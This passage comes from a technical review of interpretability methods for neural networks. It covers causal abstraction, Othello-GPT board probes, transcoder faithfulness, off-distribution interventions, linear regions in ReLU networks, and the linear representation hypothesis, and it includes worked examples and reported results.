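The direction account's prediction holds when h1 is set to 0 but fails when h2 is set to 3. It holds again when both are set, because 0 and 3 are the hidden values that the input (2, 5) produces. The opposite can happen in a network with a backup, where an account that omits the backup can correctly predict the effect of each intervention alone but fail when interventions are combined.

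### Whether prediction selects one mapping

Geiger and colleagues accept that almost any algorithm can count as implemented if researchers allow any reversible map. They argue that prediction is the better basis for deciding which maps to take seriously, because people rarely want to explain one fixed list of inputs and outputs. People have usually seen only a small sample of what a system does, and the task has vague boundaries. They may also want to know how the system will behave after further training.

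Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, as the equality circuit does, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Failure would suggest that the internal state thought to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness of faces. Geiger and colleagues cite a similar result for language models by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which using linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task. For example, one task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira.

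This criterion excludes many of the trivial maps that people could fit in practice. A map that has only memorized its training cases can't predict new ones, and Sutter and colleagues' flexible map for a random language model failed on unseen names. The lookup table in their triviality theorem covers every possible input, so it would pass any test on new inputs. But nobody could use it to predict anything, because writing the table requires knowing the answers in advance. Further training would probably also make the table invalid, since new weights produce new activation vectors.

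Parasite features are harder to rule out. The parasite feature that made a sentence's topic control its sentiment also worked on new words, so testing on new inputs of the same kind would not have exposed it.

Predictive success does not identify a single best framework. Exact descriptions predict equally well on all inputs, and Geiger and colleagues expect the best restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. They think that the hope of predicting new cases can partly justify linear maps, but that researchers will probably need more complex maps too.

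### Reading and editing an Othello board

The best-known use of this criterion involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only lists of moves, such as C5 or F4, and it had to predict a legal next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers left out every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, so memorizing games could not explain the model's accuracy.

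Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, but the best nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong. To check whether the network used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's new predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. They concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

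A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this conclusion depended on the labels. Linear probes reached up to 99.6% accuracy when each disc was labeled "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move.

Simple arithmetic shows why the labels matter. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. If a network stores m and t along separate directions, black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A straight line can separate "mine" from "yours" but not black from white. As with "green" and "grue", each vocabulary can define the other only with extra information, in this case whose turn it is.

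The new directions also worked for editing. Adding a multiple of a direction to the activations at every layer changed a disc's color with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method, so these edits didn't favor either account. Erasing a disc, which Li and colleagues had not tried, separated the accounts slightly more, with 0.02 errors for the linear method and 0.11 for the nonlinear one. The linear account was also much simpler, and it fitted the finding that some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

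Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's board representation does not fully explain its moves. From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Editing the board representation still changed the moves in this phase, so the network may combine the board with some shortcut. The edits also don't show how the network computes the board. It could use one general procedure or many narrow rules that each cover a few squares.

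Another limitation is that the edits had to cover several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that an ideal test would change the board at a single stage that all later computation passes through. Li and colleagues changed only the last position in the sequence of moves, so information about the original board could still arrive from earlier positions. The paper suggests that the network builds its board gradually, with several layers both adding to it and using it.

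The main finding has held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven kinds of language model, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found more evidence that the models represent the board internally. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes further work in which even a transformer with one layer and one attention head represented the board linearly.

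In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) ran a more demanding test, training each network on two versions of the game. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing color. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in this variant nearly as well as probes trained on the variant itself, even though the two sets of probe directions were only moderately similar. Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. A single rotation converted activations from the ordinary game into activations for the scrambled one, and its predictions on new games were nearly perfect at every layer except the last.

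### Replacements that compute the answer differently

Researchers sometimes replace part of a network with a simpler model that is easier to study. The replacement can match the original's outputs on the data but compute them differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) calls this mechanistic unfaithfulness and illustrates it with transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder uses sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation.

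Olah trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input with a separate copy of the two-neuron network. On varied data, a transcoder recovered the layer's neurons almost exactly. Olah then made about 5% of the data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature, absent from the original layer, that responded to this input and produced all three outputs at once. Training rewards sparsity, and this feature let the transcoder handle a common input with one active feature instead of three.

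A simplified version shows how the transcoder can match the layer on one input but not on a nearby one. Suppose the new feature adds ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) to each of the first three outputs, and no other feature is active near the input (1, 1, 1). On that input, the transcoder correctly returns (1, 1, 1). If x1 drops to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because each of its outputs depends on all three inputs.

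Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah penalized the transcoder for having a different Jacobian from the layer, which in effect trained it to predict the effects of small input changes as well as the outputs. The memorized feature disappeared, although some others were still slightly distorted. Olah describes these results as very preliminary. A transcoder can partly avoid the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active. In a network with superposition, matching the layer's Jacobian exactly may not be desirable, because the Jacobian also includes interference between features.

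*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in a toy network of logical operations. Features in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several later layers at once. In the toy network, the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produced the same behavior.

Testing on new inputs cannot detect every unfaithful replacement. Two procedures that correctly multiply any pair of numbers always give the same answer, so only examining or intervening on their intermediate steps could distinguish them.

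### Predicting which feature will steer a model

A description of a feature should also help predict what happens when someone strengthens or suppresses that feature. Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it most and the words it directly promotes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that features with similar descriptions can have very different effects, and that their connections to later features help tell them apart.

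In one example, a model answered "Green" when asked for the color of grass. Two active features seemed to be about green, but only one changed the answer to "Red" when suppressed. That feature was connected to later features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for writing hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colors in software. This suggested that suppressing the second feature should affect the answer when the model is asked for the hex value of green. Suppressing it changed that answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

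The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing would average 0.5.

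| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Texts and later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the promoted words, but even the best score is closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. The hex code example is more persuasive than the averages because the researchers used the connections to work out a prompt on which a seemingly inactive feature would matter.

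### Tests on systems with known answers

In a trained network, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so it is hard to check whether a test of explanations works. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a small transformer compiled from a program, and the 6502 processor. For each system, the paper tests whether more than thirty metrics can distinguish a correct high-level explanation from deliberately wrong ones.

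Metrics that compared only outputs, information content or similarity of representations were unreliable. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, but their performance varied. In six further experiments with subtle errors, interchange-intervention accuracy, the usual score for alignment maps, detected only two. Only two versions of a new metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. CAE intervenes on several variables at once, compares every variable being scored instead of just the output, and disturbs the parts that the explanation leaves out. Without this last step, it missed two of the six errors.

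Disturbing the parts that an explanation omits can reveal that it is incomplete. In one version of the two-neuron network, a third neuron, h3, outputs 4 on every input, which cancels a −4. An explanation that mentions only h1 and h2 correctly predicts the output whenever their values are exchanged between inputs. But lowering h3 to 3 on the input (5, 2) reduces the output from 3 to 2, which the explanation doesn't predict.

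About 30 interventions were enough to detect the errors in most systems. Rare errors take longer to find. If an explanation is wrong in a fraction p of cases, the chance of missing the error in n random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an explanation fails once in a thousand cases, it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of detecting a failure. Méloux and colleagues confirmed that rarer failures take more tests to detect, using compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list. The wrong explanation failed only when the smallest number came first, so detecting the error took more tests as the lists grew longer.

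This study is good evidence that a test of an explanation should include combined interventions and cover the parts the explanation leaves out. It is less helpful for choosing a map, because the team built the correct maps by hand and acknowledges that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

### States that the network never enters

One objection to all these tests is that an intervention can put a network into a state it would never enter on its own, so its behavior afterward may be weak evidence of how it normally works. In one experiment by Méloux and colleagues, for instance, random disturbances sometimes pushed the system into states it could not normally reach, which made the correct explanation look worse and the wrong one harder to detect.

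Interventions often put a network into unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric reason. Suppose a network's activation vectors all lie within a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The paper also reports abnormal activations in practice with three popular methods, including SAEs and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS).

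Some of these departures are harmless because they move the activations in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Others can switch on a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and the network may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that whether this matters depends on the claim. An unusual pathway undermines a claim about how a network normally works, but not necessarily a claim that someone can control it.

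Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test ways of detecting right answers that come from the wrong mechanism. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on after an intervention. Liu and Chen then turned them off again to see which successes had depended on them. They trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on a task about choosing between "he" and "she". For the three kinds of pathway that show up as individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways.

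On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far an activation vector is from normal ones did worse than guessing at catching such cases, because the false successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen had more success looking at later layers. They restricted each neuron to the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

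In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. But when the researchers barred a form of DAS from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes at changing a verb between singular and plural in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. The low figure for standard methods is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of false successes when the planted pathways kept every neuron within its normal range.

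The Othello edits hold up better against this objection than most. Li and colleagues also tested them on 1,000 boards that legal play could never reach. With the edits, the network's predictions averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without them. A hidden pathway would have had to produce almost exactly the right set of moves by accident. The pronoun task has only two answers, so a wrong mechanism can easily give the right one. An unnatural intervention is therefore stronger evidence when the account predicts a detailed outcome that would otherwise be unlikely.

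Failed predictions need similar care, because their importance depends on how the account will be used. The direction account of the two-neuron network fails only in states that no input produces. Someone who wants to know how the network compares two numbers can ignore these failures, but someone who plans to edit or remove neurons has good reason to prefer the neuron account.

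## Linear regions against directions in ReLU networks

The full table of linear regions provably describes a ReLU network exactly, so researchers don't have to fit anything to get it. In 2022, Black and colleagues proposed these regions, or polytopes, as a better basic unit than directions, because directions alone leave out what the nonlinearities do. But an exact description doesn't guarantee that the regions have any connection to what the network has learned.

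### The map inside each region

A second layer makes the two-neuron network a small deep one. Let it compute the distance between its inputs as before, then subtract 2 and take the size of the result:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2), k2 = ReLU(2 − h1 − h2)

y = k1 + k2

The output shows how far the gap between the inputs is from 2. On the input (5, 2), the gap is 3 and the output is 1.

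The activation pattern of an input is the list of neurons that it switches on, here h1 and k1. Let W1, W2 and W3 be the weight matrices and b1, b2 and b3 the biases. Let D1 and D2 be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each "on" neuron in a layer and a 0 for each "off" one. Within a region, multiplying by D has the same effect as ReLU, so

y = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3

Multiplying this out gives y = Ax + c, where

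A = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1

c = W3 D2 (W2 D1 b1 + b2) + b3

For the input (5, 2), A is (1, −1) and c is −2. The network has four regions:

| Value of x1 − x2 | Neurons on | Affine map |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | h1, k1 | x1 − x2 − 2 |
| Between 0 and 2 | h1, k2 | 2 − x1 + x2 |
| Between −2 and 0 | h2, k2 | 2 + x1 − x2 |
| Below −2 | h2, k1 | x2 − x1 − 2 |

A later neuron's boundary can bend where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary and can have several pieces, whereas a first-layer neuron's boundary is flat. For example, k1 switches at both x1 − x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = −2.

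Hanin and Rolnick (2019) point out in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that two neighboring activation patterns can share the same affine map. This happens, for instance, when every neuron in a later layer is off, so the earlier neurons no longer affect the output. With typical weights, however, most patterns have their own map.

### How many regions a network has

The second layer doubled the number of regions from two to four. A third layer that subtracts 1 and takes the absolute value would double it again. If each further layer subtracts half as much as the one before, a network with twenty layers has over a million regions but only 40 neurons. Forty neurons in a single layer can divide a plane into at most 821 regions. The maximum number of regions therefore grows exponentially with depth.

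Networks usually stay far below that maximum. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) suggests that the weights that reach it make up only a small fraction of all possible weights. Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper limit on the average number of regions in networks with random weights. For N neurons and n inputs, they estimate the average at no more than about

Nⁿ / n!

regardless of depth. For 40 neurons and two inputs, this gives 800. To create many more regions, a late neuron would have to switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes, which takes large or carefully coordinated weights.

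Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks learning to classify handwritten digits. The counts began near the estimate and changed little during training. They stayed at a similar level even when the networks had to memorize random data, a task where more regions should help.

The number can still be far too large to work with, because it grows so quickly with the number of inputs. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, found every region of some small trained networks. They started in one region, considered switching each neuron in turn, and checked whether any input produced the new pattern. These are their averages for networks with five inputs and 16 neurons per layer:

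| Hidden layers | Estimate (N⁵/5!) | Regions found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,700 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 280,000 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 2.1 million | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 5.0 million |

The largest of these networks has only 64 neurons. For a network with 128 neurons and eight inputs, trained on California housing data, Gaines and Bi stopped the search after 8 million regions. There are too many regions to list, but Gaines and Bi also proved that a region has, on average, at most twice as many neighbors as the network has inputs, however large the network is.

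Listing only the regions that contain data may not help much. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, recorded the activation patterns in the two ReLU layers of a small transformer trained to check nested brackets. In 220,738 samples, the first layer had 67,313 different patterns and the second had 145,834, or about two for every three samples.

The number of regions also depends on how a network learns. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted regions in a two-dimensional slice near images of clothing. An ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and an accuracy of 80%. A network trained with SimCLR, a method that doesn't use labels, had 8,080 regions and an accuracy of 76%. They propose using such measurements to indicate how well a network has learned, but the count alone is a poor guide, since the classifier had nearly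 ten times as many regions and was only four percentage points more accurate.

### Three predictions of the polytope lens

When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in the image classifier InceptionV1, the network's classification changed to "cheetah". On the direction view, making an activation vector longer should only make its concepts stronger. A direction therefore seems to keep its meaning only within some range of lengths, which the direction view doesn't specify.

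The team proposed that groups of neighboring regions carry the meaning. Two neighbors differ in the state of one neuron, so their affine maps should be similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. The team labeled each region by its spline code, the activation pattern from one chosen layer to a later one. It then tested three predictions.

The first was that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning. To look for such groups, the team clustered nearby activation vectors from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small. Most clusters had a single theme, such as a type of animal, DNA sequences or a particular emotional state. Clustering the spline codes instead also produced recognizable themes, including decimal points in numbers and references to figures and tables.

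These clusters fit the prediction, but they aren't evidence for regions over directions. Activation vectors that are close together contain similar amounts of every feature, so the direction view also predicts that they have similar meanings. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested a stronger test: taking one direction with several meanings and checking whether the meanings separate into distinct stretches along it.

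Another experiment in the paper gave some support to directions. Black and colleagues used a standard method of splitting activations into additive parts to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2 small. Most appeared to have a single meaning, and the team concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all of a layer's regions.

The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between things with different meanings. For pairs of images, the team counted the neurons whose states differed and divided by the distance between the two activation vectors. Without this division, images of different classes would have more boundaries between them because their activations are further apart. In the trained network, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it was larger in later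 layers, where activations carry more information about an image's class. An untrained network did not show this difference.

This is the paper's best evidence that regions reflect what a network has learned, although the measurement is imperfect. As Gaines and Bi note, comparing two patterns misses any boundary that a path crosses more than once. In the two-layer network above, a straight path from (3, 0) to (0, 3) switches neurons six times, but the patterns at the two ends differ in only two neurons because k1 and k2 switch and then switch back.

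The third prediction was that dense boundaries mark where a direction stops being valid. Black and colleagues scaled activation vectors up and down and recorded the density of boundaries and the network's answer, expecting the answer to change where boundaries were dense. The density peaked about halfway between the original vector and zero, and it fell as the vector grew longer. But the answer still changed many times at large lengths, where there were few boundaries. They consider the prediction only partly supported, since the boundaries seem to mark the lower end of a direction's valid range but not the upper end.

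A ReLU network's answer can change within a single linear region, because the edge of a region is where the network's formula changes, and its decision need not change there. Suppose that, within one region, scaling an activation vector by s gives "cougar" a score of 3 + s and "cheetah" a score of 1 + 2s. The answer is "cougar" when s is below 2 and "cheetah" when it is above 2, although no neuron switches on or off.

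### Objections and replies

The same commenter argued that the existence of polytopes is no evidence that they help explain a network, because every ReLU network divides its inputs into polytopes, even one with random weights. The comparisons with untrained networks partly answer this objection, since the difference between classes and the peak in density appeared only after training. These results show that training changes how the boundaries are arranged, but not that regions are easier to interpret than directions.

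The commenter also thought that the paper misdescribed the direction view, which doesn't require a network to be linear. Researchers read directions after a nonlinear step, and the nonlinearity helps turn one set of meaningful directions into the next. For example, the direction account of the two-layer network takes the difference between the inputs, drops the sign, subtracts 2 and drops the sign again. It is exact and includes both nonlinear steps. The paper's criticism therefore applies to a simpler view, in which a direction has the same effect at every length.

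Another objection was that transformers rescale activation vectors, which leaves their directions unchanged but could move them into different polytopes. This might encourage a network to store information in directions. Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, found this reasonable but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through zero, rescaling a vector never moves it across one, and the polytopes are "essentially" directions. He added that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for the nonlinearity somewhere.

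The most serious problem is how to combine regions. If one direction stands for a duck and another for a sunny day, their sum should represent a duck on a sunny day. The corresponding operation on regions is unclear. Clustering puts each activation vector in exactly one group, so ducks on sunny days might need a different group from ducks on cloudy days.

Sharkey agreed that researchers have to solve this before polytopes can be really useful. A small region might have one meaning overall and still contain several features, which clustering cannot separate. He suggested looking for directions in the space of spline codes, but expected them to interact, so simply adding them would not always work. He did not know how to get around this. In the paper, Black and colleagues say they are "not sure" whether the benefits of the polytope view outweigh its drawbacks.

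Sharkey later turned to parameter decomposition, which he discusses in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025). A network has the same weights in every region, so an explanation based on weights can describe what the regions share without listing each region.

### Merging regions and explaining single decisions

Researchers who still work with regions have to avoid listing them all. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) computes the exact affine map for one input at a time. This gives a precise local explanation, but the explanations for different inputs may have little in common.

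*REALM* divides inputs into a few approximate regions, which it calls regimes. It first trains a wide network with a single hidden layer to imitate the original network, then clusters the new network's activation patterns and fits a simple linear model to each cluster. It uses a separate linear model to explain why an input belongs to one regime and not another.

Some of the regimes are easy to recognize. For handwritten digits, they correspond to writing styles, and one contains strongly slanted 1s. The method nearly matched the original network's performance on digits, but ordinary neural networks did better on the three tabular datasets. A California housing dataset needed 150 regimes, and explanations of which regime an input belonged to were less accurate there. More regimes allow a closer fit, but each has less data, and a small change to an input can more easily move it into another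 regime.

These regimes are unions of the imitator's regions, not the original network's, so a recognizable regime is at best indirect evidence about the original.

In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) keep the original network and explain one decision exactly. Their method lists the conditions that define the input's region, adds the condition that the network's choice beats the alternatives, and removes any condition that follows from the others.

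Suppose a device acts whenever the output of the two-layer network is above 0.5. The input (5, 2) lies in the region where x1 − x2 is above 0 and above 2, and the device acts there when x1 − x2 − 2 is above 0.5. The last condition implies the other two, so the explanation is that x1 exceeds x2 by more than 2.5. On (2, 5), the method would give a separate explanation with x1 and x2 exchanged. A direction account covers both cases with the single rule that the gap between x1 and x2 exceeds 2.5.

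To explain why the network did not make another choice, the method searches outward for the nearest region where the network would have made that choice, and reports the conditions that differ. In the worst case, the search must check 2ⁿ patterns for n neurons, although Woods and colleagues expect it to end much sooner in practice. The explanations can also be hard to read, because each condition can involve every input and a larger network can add more conditions. They concede that the results are "arguably not very satisfying", and they have not yet tested the explanations with users.

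### Smooth activations and attention

The smooth activation functions in many current language models remove the sharp boundaries that define these regions. GELU, for example, multiplies a neuron's total t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This factor is about 0.02 when t is −2, 0.5 when t is 0, and about 0.98 when t is 2. ReLU's factor is either 0 or 1 and stays the same throughout a region, but GELU's changes whenever t changes, so a GELU network generally has no region in which it follows a single affine map.

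Sharkey points to earlier work that extends the polytope view to smooth activation functions by replacing each 0 or 1 in the spline code with a number in between. The code then describes a blend of affine maps, and the blend varies with the input. The codes that Black and colleagues clustered in GPT-2 record which neurons were above a threshold. Because GPT-2 uses GELU, which is smooth, inputs with the same code don't necessarily share an affine map.

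Attention causes a separate difficulty, even in a transformer with ReLU neurons. It multiplies information from different positions in a text by weights that also depend on the text, and a product of two changing quantities is not affine. McCann chose ReLU so that the patterns could be counted, but they describe each ReLU layer separately, not the whole transformer. Black and colleagues left the extension to attention open. Regions in a language model therefore need another definition, such as one based on Gaussian clusters of activations, and the theorem about exactness no longer applies.

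### How much detail the behavior requires

Proportionality suggests a way to choose between regions and directions because it rules out both too much and too little detail. None of these studies tested the following inference from that requirement.

Regions are too fine if crossing a boundary leaves the behavior unchanged, which may be true of many boundaries in a large network. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) mentions earlier work arguing that the number of regions can overestimate how nonlinear a network effectively is. Directions alone are too coarse if the effect of a direction reverses across a boundary.

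Both problems occur in the two-layer network. Increasing x1 − x2 lowers the output when the difference is 1 but raises it when the difference is 3, so it is wrong to say that this direction simply raises or lowers the output. Widening the gap between the inputs lowers the output if the gap is below 2 and raises it if the gap is above 2, whichever input is larger. Someone who only wants to know the effect of widening the gap therefore doesn't need all four regions. The boundary at x1 = x2 doesn't affect this answer, so the most proportional explanation uses the direction x1 − x2 without its sign and one boundary, at a gap of 2.

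The boundary at x1 = x2 does matter when the question is what a small increase in x1 does, because the effect is opposite on the two sides. So we can use proportionality to decide which boundaries to keep only after choosing the behavior to explain.

Checking boundaries one at a time can also miss a pattern that connects the regions. In the network with ten copies of |x1 − x2|, all 1,024 regions have different affine maps, so this check would not justify merging any of them, even though ten directions describe them all.

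Researchers could apply this to a trained network by measuring how much the behavior changes at the boundaries that ordinary inputs cross, and how often the effect of a direction reverses. The existing evidence is mixed. In one layer of GPT-2, many directions seemed to keep their meaning across regions, which suggests that the regions are finer than necessary there. In InceptionV1, scaling an activation vector changed the network's answer, so the vector's direction alone did not determine the answer. But many of those changes happened where there were few boundaries, so a list of regions would not have shown where to expect them.

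## Local regions against global directions in language models

Most language models have no exact linear regions because they use smooth activation functions and attention. Some researchers have therefore looked for a different kind of region by grouping nearby activation vectors. Whether these regions describe a model better than directions do depends partly on which of several claims researchers mean by "the linear representation hypothesis".

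### What the hypothesis claims

Chris Olah tried to state the hypothesis precisely in an update that Anthropic published in July 2024. The definition has two parts, both of which Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, later set out to break:

- **Composition as addition.** A model represents several features at once by adding their vectors. "Feedback in an informal style" is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style.
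- **Intensity as scaling.** The length of a feature's vector shows how strong the feature is, or how confident the model is that it is present. If a text probably refers to Monday but is ambiguous, the model adds a shorter Monday vector.

The 2022 definition by Elhage and colleagues also required each feature to be a single direction. Olah now treats that as a separate, less important claim. A feature may occupy a plane or a curved surface, as long as each point on it keeps its meaning when the vector gets longer or shorter. Each point then lies on a ray from zero, and meaning changes only when the angle changes. Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that if addition and scaling fail, "it's back to the drawing board".

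Researchers also disagree about how many features the hypothesis covers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The weak version is hard to doubt but implies little. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. For example, a rotation preserves the angles between directions, but a general linear map does not. Those angles therefore have no meaning in a hypothesis that treats all linear maps of a representation as equivalent.

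Some of the best evidence for linear structure concerns angles. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions for 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, by averaging the differences between activation vectors for ten pairs of opposites. They measured the positions of 360 words along each direction in two Llama models and compared them with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to over 0.8.

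They then pushed a word's vector along one direction and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving two units along the first also moves the vector one unit along the second. For example, making "piano" more beautiful should also make the model more likely to call it soft. The side effects matched this quantitative prediction about interventions, although the effects were much smaller in the larger model.

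A representation from one model can work in another. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, gave one model the prompt "The capital of Germany is". They then rotated and rescaled another model's activation vector for "France" and used it to replace the first model's vector at "Germany". The answer changed to "Paris". Across 12 models, such swaps had a median success rate of 41%, compared with 55% when the model received its own vector for "France". More flexible maps rarely did better. This is strong evidence that the models share a geometry, but it doesn't show that the geometry consists of directions, because rotation and rescaling would also preserve circles and clusters.

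### Days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week, and the months, in calendar order around a circle. This is the best-known exception to the view that every feature is one direction. They found the circles by grouping similar directions from an SAE's dictionary, rebuilding activation vectors from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. Each day is about 51 degrees from the next, so "two days after Saturday" is a turn of about 103 degrees. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday. When Engels and colleagues moved a model's activations around the circle, its answers to such questions changed predictably.

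The circle doesn't have to violate addition or scaling. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that each day is still a linearly separable point. If the circle has radius 1, Monday is at 1 along its own direction, Sunday and Tuesday are at 0.62, and the other days are lower, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday.

Researchers have reported many other curved structures, including a helix for numbers and a layout of colors that resembles human color perception. Small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained to repeat sequences are a more serious exception. These networks distinguished positions in a sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction, so scaling the vector changed its meaning. Hewitt considers this a great counterexample to strong versions of the hypothesis, but notes that such networks are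 not obviously similar to large language models.

Olah suggested a test for whether the weekdays form one continuous feature or seven separate ones. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for continuity. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran this test and others in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences such as "It was 11 pm on Tuesday", covering 22 different clock hours. Changing the hour moved the activation vector at most 6.3 degrees around the circle of weekdays, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the hour did.

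In another test, the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activations halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by between one and two hours. So the model does represent the time of day, but not as positions between days on the circle.

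Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle of days at a constant speed in an early layer and observed a late one. The late layer changed little near each day and rapidly between days. A map of the model's sensitivity to small disturbances had seven areas of low sensitivity, one for each day, which extended outward like spokes. Earlier work had found smooth changes along the circle, but only when researchers intervened close to the output.

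These results support each side in part. The calm areas look like regions within which exact position hardly matters. But when the text made the day less certain, the activations moved inward along a spoke, by 21 to 27% when two days were equally likely, which is what intensity as scaling predicts. Changing the preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together, as composition as addition predicts. The weekday circle, long the standard exception, therefore seems to meet both of Olah's conditions fairly well. Gupta and colleagues warn that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and that researchers don't yet know whether calm areas reliably mark the activations that ordinary text produces. Color would be a better test of a continuous concept.

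### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe a model's activations with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical method from the 1990s. It treats the activation vectors as a collection of clouds, each with its own center and its own main directions of variation. A vector x in region k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

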